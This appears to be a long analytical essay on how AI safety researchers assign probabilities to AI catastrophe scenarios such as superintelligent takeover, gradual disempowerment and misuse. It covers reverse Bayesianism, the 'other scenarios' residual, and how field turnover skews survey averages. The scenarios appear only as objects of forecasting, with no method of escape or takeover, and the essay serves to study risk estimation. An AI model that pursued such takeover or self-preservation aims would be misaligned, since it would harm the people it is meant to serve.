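The survey's only evidence on how estimates changed is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. That is about 52 people if all 75 answered. The sampling error for a sample of that size is around five percentage points, so a clear majority had lowered their estimates, or at least believed they had.

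Reverse Bayesianism requires old probabilities to shrink by a common factor, which can explain a fall of this kind. Suppose a researcher joined the field knowing of only two scenarios, and assigned 60% of the risk to superintelligence and 40% to war. She later learns of a third. The table shows two ways she could revise her shares.

| | First year | Proportional rescaling | Change of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
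| Superintelligence | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| War | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| New scenario | not listed | 50% | 30% |
| Superintelligence to war | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 4 |

In the middle column, she halves both old shares to make room for the new scenario, as the rule requires. In the last column, she takes the new scenario's share entirely from superintelligence, which leaves superintelligence with a smaller share than war. Her estimate for superintelligence falls from 60% to 30% in both columns, so she is among the 69% either way. The result gives only the direction of change for one scenario, so it cannot distinguish between the two columns.

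The remaining 31% do not help much to test proportional rescaling either. Someone who had reserved some probability for scenarios she could not name might have moved part of it to Christiano's scenarios. She could then follow the rule without changing her superintelligence estimate. A higher estimate would be stronger evidence against the rule, because under it, adding a new possibility never raises the probability of an old one. Clarke and colleagues do not report how many people had raised their estimates.

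They also leave open whether "lowered" refers to the scenario's share of the risk or to its overall probability. In the earlier example, scenario A stayed at 6% when the forecaster reclassified some futures as catastrophic, but its share of the total fell from 60% to 40%. She could honestly answer yes or no if asked whether she had lowered her estimate for A.

The size of the fall would have been more informative than its direction. In 2020 the two scenarios in *What failure looks like* had mean shares of 15% to 18% each, or 30% to 36% together. If a typical respondent had added only those two since her first year, proportional rescaling would have cut her superintelligence share by about a third, so she would have needed to start at between 21% and 28% to reach the 2020 mean of 15% to 18%. If she had started at 60%, she must also have added other scenarios or changed the ratios between the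 existing ones. This calculation is rough because it treats group averages as one person's answers. The organisers could have done it properly by asking each respondent for a starting figure.

### Other reasons for the fall

Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may now give relatively higher probabilities to other scenarios "happening first". If so, respondents need not have become more sceptical of a fast takeoff or of the superintelligence scenario's other assumptions.

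If scenarios pre-empt each other in this way, the ratios should change. The last column of the table is an example. Suppose the researcher expects any catastrophic war to come before the other two catastrophes, and expects the new scenario to arrive before superintelligence can in half of the remaining cases. War then keeps its 40%, and the other two get 30% each. The probability of the superintelligence scenario relative to war has halved, even though she has found no fault with that scenario. If most of the 69% reasoned like this, the fall would be evidence that safety researchers do not rescale proportionally and that they had a good reason not to.

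Some respondents had probably changed their minds about the superintelligence scenario. Clarke and colleagues mention recent criticism of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original scenarios, and anyone who accepted Christiano's argument against a sudden takeover had a reason to lower the probability of superintelligence relative to war or misuse. That makes superintelligence an especially poor test of the ratio rule.

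The figure also depends on memory, because respondents had to compare their current estimate with one from their first year in the field, when many may never have put a number on it. Someone who remembers that "everyone used to worry about superintelligence" could infer that she did too. The meaning of the label may also have changed for her. Clarke and colleagues concede that they probably should not have named the scenario after the book, which describes many scenarios. In 2015 a newcomer might have used "superintelligence" for any takeover by misaligned AI. By 2020 she had separate names for a takeover by one system and a takeover by many, so she would give the first a lower probability even if she thought a takeover of some kind was as likely as before.

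Respondents also entered the field at different times. Most of the scenarios other than superintelligence had become prominent only in the roughly four years before the summary came out. Someone who entered in 2014 could have learned of them one at a time, while someone who entered in late 2019 may have learned of all five scenarios within a month. If recent entrants had lowered their estimates as often as earlier ones, newly named scenarios would be an unlikely cause. The published summary does not break down the 69% by year of entry, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

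Finally, the survey reached only people who still worked in the field. A researcher who lost faith in the superintelligence scenario and found no other convincing had little reason to stay. Suppose a hundred researchers all start out worried about superintelligence, and sixty of them later lower their estimates. Thirty of the sixty adopt a newer scenario and stay, while the other thirty adopt none and leave. A survey of the seventy who remain would show that 43% had lowered their estimates and that all of those had adopted a newer scenario, although 60% of the original hundred had lowered theirs and only half of those had adopted one. Such a survey would understate how many people changed their minds and overstate how often a new scenario replaced the old one.

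### The data that a test would need

To test proportional rescaling, researchers would need the probabilities that the same people gave for two old scenarios on two dates, and a record of when each person learned of the new scenario. The record is needed to tell whether each person learned of it between the two answers or already knew of it when they first answered.

Surveying a fresh sample each time and comparing average shares, as ESPAI does for total risk, is not enough to test proportional rescaling, because average ratios can change when every individual's ratio stays the same. Suppose one researcher gives superintelligence 80% and war 20%, and a colleague gives them 20% and 80%. Each scenario averages 50%. The first researcher then learns of a new scenario, gives it 50%, and halves her old shares to 40% and 10%. Her colleague thinks the new scenario is impossible and changes nothing.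 The averages are now 30% for superintelligence and 45% for war, so superintelligence appears to have lost a third of its weight relative to war, even though both researchers followed the rule exactly.

Researchers should also choose two old scenarios whose relative likelihood the new scenario gives no reason to revise. War and misuse would have been a better pair than superintelligence and war for studying the response to Christiano's post, because the post had less bearing on whether war or misuse is the likelier cause of disaster. It is easier to find a new scenario that is irrelevant to such a comparison than to be sure that it is irrelevant, so researchers could ask participants directly whether anything they had read had changed their view of either old scenario.

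Clarke and colleagues let respondents choose probabilities from a list, because people reason poorly about very small numbers when they have to supply their own. But a list can be too coarse for a test of ratios. Someone who gives war 10% and misuse 5%, then gives a new scenario 20%, should lower the first two to 8% and 4%. If the list has no options between 5% and 10% or between 2% and 5%, the nearest options are still 10% and 5%, so her answers stay the same. With median shares as low as those in the 2020 survey, this problem would affect many respondents.

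### Later surveys

No later survey appears to meet all four requirements. The closest in format is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and may revise their answers. For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts divided probability among levels of harm over the next five years, assuming that organisations and governments would make no extra effort to reduce AI risks. The highest level included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave that level a mean probability of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for centralisation of power.

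This study asked the same people about many scenarios more than once, and its data are public. But the list of 24 risks was fixed from the start, so no new scenario was added between rounds. The risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These chances add up to more than 100%, which is coherent only because several of the risks could happen together or lead to one another, so they can't be treated as shares of one catastrophe.

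A small change to this design would have made it a real test of proportional rescaling. The organisers could have withheld one unfamiliar risk from a randomly chosen half of the panel in the first round, then introduced it in the second. If the ratios between the other risks changed more in that half than in the half that saw the full list from the start, the added risk would be the likely cause. Experts who already knew of the withheld risk would have to say so, and the whole panel would have to rate the same pair of older risks.

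Other recent projects do not report a probability for each scenario. Kestin and Soares questioned the same people before and after a talk and recorded how much they already knew, but asked only about total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, and its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their overall probabilities for a global catastrophe caused by AI. For a smaller harmful event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the report ranks the routes that forecasters most often expected, led by errors in critical infrastructure and by cyberattacks, but gives no probability for each. ESPAI asks about eleven scenarios, but it measures concern rather than probability and mostly surveys different people each time.

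*Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, describes a systematic review that aims to catalogue existing threat models and eventually bring researchers closer to agreement about them. The review does not collect probabilities, but a catalogue with publication dates could help a future survey choose its scenarios and establish when participants could first have read about each one.

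Surveying the 75 respondents from 2020 again may still be the quickest way to test proportional rescaling. They gave shares for war and misuse before gradual disempowerment was named in 2025. Clarke and colleagues could ask them for those two shares again, and ask when they first read about gradual disempowerment. The blanks in the old answers would also be useful, because respondents who skipped a scenario in 2020 had probably spent less than an hour on it, and some will have studied it since. The comparison requires that the organisers can still match the 2020 answers to the people who gave them.

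## The “other scenarios” answer as a measure of recognised unawareness

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave "other scenarios" a median share of 20% and a mean of 25%, more than they gave any of the five listed scenarios. This could be a sign of recognised unawareness. Safety researchers may have thought that if AI caused an existential catastrophe, there was a one in four or five chance that it would happen in a way nobody had yet imagined.

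The number alone is weak support for this reading. A respondent with no views could split 100% evenly among the six options and give each about 17%. If the organisers had merged the two parts of *What failure looks like* into one option, the same respondent would have given "other scenarios" 20%. Most respondents reported low confidence, so some may have answered roughly this way. But an even split can't explain the whole result, because the medians for the five listed scenarios were only 10% to 12.5%.

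### What respondents could have counted as "other"

Some respondents used written comments to describe specific scenarios that were missing from the list. According to the organisers, most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had been explored in less detail than the five on the list. For these respondents, at least part of the "other scenarios" answer referred to something they had already imagined. The size of that part is unknown, because the published summary does not give the number of comments or the probability assigned to each scenario.

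Critch named multipolar failure seven months after the survey. A respondent who had already heard some version of it could also have counted it under "other scenarios". Critch's post might still have changed her estimate, but only through its arguments.

Other futures combine several scenarios and fit none of them well. For example, governments might hand decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, the systems' mistakes might start a war, and one side might then use AI to design a plague. Respondents could reasonably have put this under war, under part 1 of *What failure looks like*, or under "other scenarios". Rules for borderline cases remove only some of this ambiguity. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it required a person to use AI as a weapon, but they accepted that some cases still fitted two categories.

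Recognised unawareness is only the probability that remains after subtracting these two kinds of scenario, which a respondent reserves for possibilities she has not conceived of. One person's 20% might consist of 12% for a scenario she has discussed with colleagues, 5% for mixtures and 3% for the unimagined. Another person might reserve the whole 20% for the unimagined, and the two answers would look identical in the data.

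Respondents were also told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. A respondent who skipped war but wanted her answers to total 100% may have added war's share to "other scenarios".

Researchers could separate the components by asking about each one. But listing three kinds of "other scenario" would probably raise the total that respondents assign to them, as the unpacking effect predicts, so a random half of the sample should get the single "other scenarios" option for comparison.

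### How to assign probability to something indescribable

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) show how a person's choices could reveal the probability that person gives to something they cannot describe. Their 2013 theory applied to people who act as if their list of possibilities were complete. The 2014 model adds an outcome called x, which means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none.

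In their example, a patient can take an old drug or a newly approved one that did better in tests. Either drug can succeed, fail, or have a long-term side effect that nobody can yet describe (x). With three possible outcomes for each drug, there are nine states. The patient can fully describe four of them, and the other five include x for at least one drug. If doctors have prescribed the old drug for years without trouble, she may assign zero probability to the three states in which it leads to x, and some probability to the two in which only the new drug does.

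Bets can reveal how much probability the patient gives to unknown outcomes. Suppose one ticket pays £100 if both drugs would lead to outcomes already on the list, and another pays £100 with a known probability. If she is indifferent between the tickets when the known probability is 85%, she gives the unknown outcomes 15%. She can make this choice without picturing a side effect, as long as she knows that people could later check whether an outcome had been on the list.

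Her ordinary choices can also show that she takes unknown outcomes into account. She might rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one, and still take the old drug herself. That makes sense if she thinks the new drug is more likely to have an unforeseen side effect and fears what it could be. Karni and Vierø represent this fear separately from the probability by giving the unknown outcome its own value.

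Bets about an existential catastrophe are harder to arrange, since nobody could collect the winnings after human extinction. Authors also name AI threat models before the catastrophe has happened, whereas the patient in the drug example learns of the side effect after the drug causes it. Researchers could bet on whether, by 2030, most of their colleagues will give at least 5% to a scenario that was not on the 2020 list. Such a bet would measure how many new ideas they expect to find convincing, rather than how likely an unimagined catastrophe is.

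When the patient learns of a new side effect, each of the five states that included x splits into several. Some contain the new side effect, and others still contain x, which now stands for whatever remains unknown. Karni and Vierø apply the ratio rule separately to two groups of states. The old describable states keep their ratios to each other, and so do the old states that contained x, if the probabilities of the states each one split into are added together. The rule does not determine how much probability moves between the two groups.

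The probability left on the unknown can therefore fall, rise or stay the same. Karni and Vierø give the mapping of the Earth as an example of a fall, because each region that explorers found left fewer to discover. The discovery of DNA's structure had the opposite effect, because it answered some questions in biology but raised others, and gave people reason to think they knew less than they had believed.

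The table shows three ways a respondent could adjust her answers to give a new scenario a 10% share. She begins with 15% on each of five listed scenarios and 25% on "other scenarios".

| | Before | Residual falls | Residual stays the same | Residual rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five listed scenarios | 15% | 15% | 13% | 12% |
| New scenario | not listed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Other scenarios | 25% | 15% | 25% | 30% |

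The five listed scenarios stay equally likely in every column, so she obeys the ratio rule each time. If her residual stays the same or rises, the probabilities of the listed scenarios must shrink by a common factor. If it falls, they may shrink, stay the same or grow. For example, she might conclude from the new scenario that few surprises remain and cut the residual to 10%. Each listed scenario then rises to 16%. The 2013 theory has no residual and does not allow such a rise.

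Forecasters meet new threat models repeatedly. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to a series of discoveries. A person in the model knows she may learn of new outcomes, but can't plan for each one because she can't describe it. Instead, she relies on estimates and revises them as her awareness grows. When Vierø applies the model to asset prices, prices and expectations of future prices fluctuate with each change in awareness, even though the investors knew that discoveries were possible. Similarly, a forecaster who had reserved some probability for scenarios she hadn't imagined could still change her estimates a good deal when a new threat model appeared.

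### Whether a catch-all can have a definite probability

Statisticians argued over this problem long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017), George Barnard pointed out to Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. To give probabilities to hypotheses, a scientist would therefore have to list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

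Dennis Lindley thought this objection was a red herring. In his reply in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), he said that a scientist's probabilities are conditional on there being nothing new, and that she would include a brilliant new hypothesis if someone proposed one. Maurice Bartlett objected that its probability would then be zero one day and something else the next. Lindley answered that it had never been zero, because he could give all other hypotheses together a small probability, ε.

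Lindley's answer works for some questions about AI risk. Someone comparing war with misuse doesn't need a value for ε, because it doesn't affect the ratio of the two risks. But anyone stating the total risk must decide how large ε is and how much of it is catastrophic. The respondents in 2020 had to give a number for "other scenarios", so they couldn't leave ε unspecified either.

Even after choosing a value for "other scenarios", a person may have no good way to revise it. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists compare only "seriously proposed" hypotheses and put everything else into a catch-all. To update the catch-all by Bayes' rule, they would need to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. If powerful AI systems run for five years without a disaster, a forecaster can ask how likely that would be if a sudden takeover were coming, or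 if humans were gradually losing control. She can hardly estimate how likely it would be if disaster were coming by a route that no one has imagined.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) keeps the catch-all but describes it with sets of probability assignments instead of a single one. Its method divides the catch-all into a newly proposed theory and a new catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities. Respondents could have done something similar if the organisers had let them give a range, such as "between 5% and 40%". Wide ranges would have shown how uncertain the median of 20% was.

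Karni and Vierø give the unknown a definite probability, but they argue that adding "none of the above" to a standard model would not be enough. The standard approach fixes the set of states in advance, so it cannot represent the chance of discovering an outcome the person doesn't know about. It would also treat the unknown outcome like any other, so she would have to compare known prizes with receiving that outcome for certain.

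In some settings, past experience provides a number. Karni and Vierø cite a rule named after the mathematician Augustus De Morgan for the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species. After N observations, with t species known, the chance is

P(new species) = 1 / (N + t + 1).

A collector who has caught 94 butterflies from five species would therefore give a sixth species a 1% chance on the next catch. There have been no AI catastrophes, so N is zero, and with five known scenarios the formula gives a sixth a probability of 1/6, or about 17%, the same as an even split among six options. The rule works for butterflies because catches accumulate. Without observations, the result depends entirely on how many scenarios are listed, so it would change if someone divided the list into more or fewer of them.

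### Other estimates of unforeseen risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord separated the risks he could describe from those he could not. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) reproduces his estimates for the next hundred years. Ord gave 1 in 30 to "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", meaning unidentified dangers of human origin, and 1 in 50 to "other anthropogenic risks". The second category probably covers dangers he could describe, because his list of risks includes dystopian scenarios but his table has no separate figure for them.

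Ord's figure for unforeseen risks covers all technologies, so it does not measure how much he allowed for new accounts of AI catastrophe. In a comment on the essay, Stefan Schubert noted that there may be few risks outside Ord's broad categories, but people may still discover new dangers within them, including new ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who accepted a new AI threat model would then subdivide or raise Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and leave his 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks unchanged.

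Nuclear winter is an earlier example of a new danger within a known category. People worried from 1945 that nuclear war could end humanity, but scientists did not identify nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, until the early 1980s. Ord thinks the earlier worry was reasonable. Someone who in 1950 had assigned some probability to unknown effects of nuclear war could have moved part of it to nuclear winter thirty years later without changing her estimate of the total risk.

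Numerical estimates of unforeseen risk are rare. Dickens found only one besides Ord's. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's figure is about 33 times as high.

Dickens argues that even Ord's figure may be too low. Experts in 1930 would have missed most of the dangers that now look largest, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, so today's experts may be missing equally large ones. But he also considers that new risks may look large only because there has been little time to collect evidence against them. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, which is good evidence that asteroids are a small threat, but it has no comparable record with advanced AI. If people overrate new dangers in this way, they could at first assign too much of their residual to a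 newly named threat model.

### Why subtraction is unreliable

When forecasters give a total and several components but no residual, it is tempting to subtract the components from the total. This is correct only if no catastrophe belongs to two components. With two named routes, T₁ and T₂, the probability of an unlisted route is

P(unlisted) = P(catastrophe) − P(T₁) − P(T₂) + P(T₁ and T₂).

Suppose a forecaster's total is 12%, and she gives one route 6% and the other 5%. If 2% of the probability belongs to catastrophes that fit both descriptions, her residual is 3%. Subtracting both routes from the total gives only 1%, because it counts the overlap twice. If her total were 10%, the residual would be 1%, but the same subtraction would give minus 1%.

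Ord's estimates show how large the error can be, because he gave both a total and a figure for unforeseen risks. He put the total risk at one in six, or 16.7%. The other risks in his table add up to about 15.7%, so subtraction leaves 1% for unforeseen risks, less than a third of the 3.3% he gave them. With that 3.3% included, his estimates add up to 19%. If the risks were independent, some futures would contain more than one catastrophe, and the probability of at least one would be about 17.8%. This overlap would explain roughly half the gap between 19% and 16.7%.

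Rounding could explain the rest. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and are not precise. If his "1 in 10" for AI stood for 9%, the remainder would double from 1% to 2%. A remainder calculated by subtraction includes the rounding errors of every other estimate, and it is usually smaller than most of those estimates.

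In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the total risk of catastrophe and the part related to AI. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. That leaves 5% for other causes, but the experts disagreed about what those were. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. The first group might count a pandemic that terrorists engineered with some help from a chatbot as AI-related, while the second might not.

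The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in a slow one. This avoided the common error of subtracting one group median from another, which can produce a remainder that matches no respondent's estimates. But even each respondent's own remainder here consists mostly of familiar dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, so it is a poor measure of possibilities nobody has imagined.

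### What a good measure would predict

If "other scenarios" were a good measure of recognised unawareness, its share would usually fall when someone named a convincing threat model, by about as much as the new scenario gained. The exception would be a scenario that led people to think more surprises remained.

This prediction can be made more exact. Let u be a respondent's residual before she learns of the new scenario, g the share she then gives that scenario, and u′ her residual afterwards. If she leaves the right amount of room for discoveries, then on average

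u = g + u′.

The right-hand side covers everything missing from her original list. If she expected this sum to be 35% after the next discovery, she would already think the missing scenarios deserved 35%, and she should answer 35% today instead of 25%. In the table of three ways to make room for a new scenario, the sum is 25% if her residual falls, 35% if it stays the same and 40% if it rises. A higher sum can be reasonable in a single case, since one scenario may be a real surprise. But if the sum exceeded the original residual for most people and most new scenarios, respondents would be underestimating the missing scenarios. The fault-tree experiment, in which people underestimated the causes missing from a diagram, makes this plausible.

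The test would work only if the new scenario's probability had previously been part of the "other scenarios" estimate. If someone had already counted coups under misuse, or much of gradual disempowerment under part 1 of *What failure looks like*, her "other scenarios" answer would hardly change when those scenarios were named, even if it had been a good measure of what she had not imagined.

No published survey appears to have asked the same people the "other scenarios" question twice, so nobody yet knows whether the residual falls when a new threat model is named. The written comments from 2020 would help interpret a repeat survey. If a respondent had already described something like AI-enabled coups under "other scenarios", a later fall in their residual would show only that the scenario now had a name. A similar fall among people who had not thought of it would be much better evidence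 that they had allowed for scenarios they had not imagined.

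## Surveys of AI safety researchers and the effect of changing membership

People who work on AI safety tend to hear of a new threat model soon after someone names it, so if new scenarios change risk estimates, their answers should show it early. Survey organisers asked people in or near the field for a total probability of catastrophe at least six times between 2008 and 2026. But the questions and the people invited changed each time, and the field grew so fast that most of its members in 2025 had probably joined since 2022.

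### The surveys from 2008 to 2026

The earliest poll took place in July 2008 at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median was 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. Most people at the conference were experts on other dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, so this was hardly a survey of AI safety researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they thought some might have meant zero.

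The 2008 answers, given six years before *Superintelligence* came out, hint at the threat model participants had in mind. The median estimate was 5% both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI killing everyone, whereas for nuclear war the medians were 10% and 1%. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. That fits a fast takeover much better than a gradual loss of control.

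The scenario survey of August 2020 found a median total risk of 10%. The next figures came from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

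Respondents could interpret "drastically less" in different ways. Bensinger later said he would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, while Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of it. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but said the answer would be around 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

Another think tank, Rethink Priorities, ran a larger survey the following year. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. The survey included a question about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, but the public announcement gives no figure for the answers. Rethink Priorities asks readers of the separate summary to follow a policy on sharing its contents.

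Conjecture, an AI company in London, surveyed its own staff in April 2023 and received 23 replies (Conjecture, 2023). The median estimate was 70% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and 80% when all AI-related causes, such as deliberate misuse, were included. The same people answered both questions, and the broader event got the higher median, unlike in ESPAI.

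The most recent figures come from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before the event, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

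| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | People invited | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | Conference participants | Not reported | 5% | Not reported |
| Scenario survey, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 135 safety and governance researchers | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021, first question | Future drastically worse from too little technical safety research | None | About 117 people from six organisations | 44 | 20% | About 30% |
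| Bensinger, 2021, second question | Future drastically worse from AI that does not do what its deployers intended | None | The same | 44 | 30% | About 40% |
| Staff of one company, 2023, loss of control | Extinction or disempowerment | None | All staff | 22 | 70% | 59% |
| Staff of one company, 2023, any AI cause | Extinction or disempowerment | None | All staff | 22 | 80% | 71% |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Summit attendees | 59 published | 25% | 34% |

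### Why the rows do not form a trend

The 5% in the first row and the 25% in the last row share a deadline, but they are not comparable estimates of AI risk because the 2026 question did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the side effects of technological progress, and gave nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation as an example. The closest match from 2008 is therefore the 19% for extinction from any cause. The 2026 question also included disempowerment, which could easily account for the remaining six points. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

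Who is invited to a survey affects its results even more. Conjecture's loss-of-control question used almost the same wording as ESPAI's, and the two surveys took place about six months apart. The median answer was 70% among Conjecture's staff and 10% among the conference authors. A new threat model could not plausibly change estimates by that much.

Even the groups that look most alike gave very different estimates. The 2020 survey produced a lower figure than Bensinger's survey a year later. Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey, said its figure should have been higher because it also covered catastrophes unrelated to a shortage of technical research or to AI that disobeys its deployers. He and Bensinger suggested several reasons for the difference, including the wording, chance, and that people may have wanted to please an organiser known to think the risk was high. Bensinger also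 noted that the 2020 survey offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have led respondents to think low answers were normal.

### How new members change an average

A formula can separate the composition effect from changes of opinion. Divide the group into parts, such as early members and newcomers. Each part has a share of the membership and a mean estimate at each date. Then

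change in mean = Σ (average share × change in group mean) + Σ (average group mean × change in share),

where Σ means adding up over the parts, and each "average" is the midpoint between the two dates. The first sum measures changes of opinion within the parts. The second is the composition effect. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition and use it to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

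Suppose a field has 100 members whose mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 40%. After someone publishes a convincing new threat model, the members' mean rises to 45%. Meanwhile, 200 newcomers join, whose mean estimate has stayed at 15%.

| | Share before | Share after | Mean before | Mean after | Opinion effect (points) | Composition effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early members | 100% | 33.3% | 40% | 45% | +3.3 | −28.3 |
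| Newcomers | 0% | 66.7% | 15% | 15% | 0 | +10.0 |
| Whole field | 100% | 100% | 40% | 25% | +3.3 | −18.3 |

The field's mean estimate falls by 15 points even though nobody lowered their estimate and a third of the members raised theirs. Someone who compared only the two averages would conclude that the new threat model had reassured people.

The calculation needs an earlier estimate from the newcomers, but no earlier survey of the field would have included them. If they would have said 5% before the threat model appeared, they too raised their estimates, by ten points. The opinion effect is then +6.7 points and the composition effect is −21.7. The total change is still −15 points, so the field's averages can't be used to tell which version is correct.

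The mean estimate can also rise even though every member has become less worried. Suppose that in a group of 100, half put the risk at 40% and half at 10%, so the mean is 25%. Later, the first half lowers its estimate to 35% and the second half to 8%. If 30 people from the second half then leave for other work, the mean among the remaining 70 is 27.3%.

The formula applies only to means, because medians do not split in this way. The calculation is therefore impossible for a survey that publishes only a median.

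### How much the membership has changed

*What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* estimates that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff by 2025. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, they would have made up only 36% of the field in 2025.

Governance, policy and advocacy also grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half, rising from about 100 people to 500, while technical research grew from about 300 to 600. Some of the new jobs are in government. The organisation lists behind the 2025 count include 135 full-time posts at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and an American government centre, none of which existed before 2023. Others are at companies, including an estimated 40 at Anthropic, which started in 2021, and in university groups, including those at Stanford and Peking University.

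These counts are approximate because they cover organisations known for safety work and miss many researchers elsewhere. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 full-time technical researchers, but the list had 10. Someone at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 staff, however, thought that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The person who compiled the counts suspects that academic safety research has grown faster than the new organisations, which would make the true total higher.

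A survey of individuals also found many newcomers. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. If the technical field had grown by 26% a year, as the head counts imply, and nobody had left, the figure would have been 63%. Either many people leave, or newcomers were overrepresented in the sample. Overrepresentation is quite possible, since Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents by posting on an online forum.

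### Differences by employer and background

Turnover changes the average only if newcomers' views differ from those of the people already there. In Bensinger's survey, answers varied widely by employer. On his second question, the mean was about 80% for the five respondents from MIRI and 21% for those from OpenAI. Removing the five MIRI respondents lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

The five MIRI employees account for part of the gap between the 2021 survey and the one from 2020. They were five of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, whereas MIRI employed only one of the 43 who did so in 2020. Their mean estimate was 80% and that of the other 22 was 27.8%, so the mean for all 27 was (5 × 80% + 22 × 27.8%) / 27, or about 37%. If MIRI's share had been one in 43, as in 2020, the mean would have been 29%, which removes more than half of the gap with the 2020 mean of 23%.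 MIRI's larger share doesn't explain the whole increase, because the median among the other 22 was 26%, well above the 2020 median of 10%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with academics and industry engineers who work on AI more generally. Participants rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry engineers 3.57. If the safety field recruited typical academics and engineers and they kept their views, its average estimate of catastrophic risk would fall. But people who move into safety work are unlikely to be typical of their former colleagues. The sample of safety researchers was also very small, probably about seven people, because its published averages are all multiples of one seventh.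 Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

In the same study, 70 per cent of the academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. This is one of the older arguments in the field, but it is new to someone who arrives from another part of computer science. A newcomer may raise her estimate of the risk after reading ten-year-old papers. If a new threat model comes out in the same year, readers of a survey that does not ask when people joined the field could wrongly attribute the increase to that model.

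### People who join and people who leave

Concern about AI is one of the main reasons to work on its safety. Astral Codex Ten noted that people in safety and governance are already worried when it compared the 2020 survey with surveys of AI experts in general. A reader of the summit results added that people who think human-level AI is far away have less reason to join, and that people concerned mainly with present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The summit data give this some support. Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

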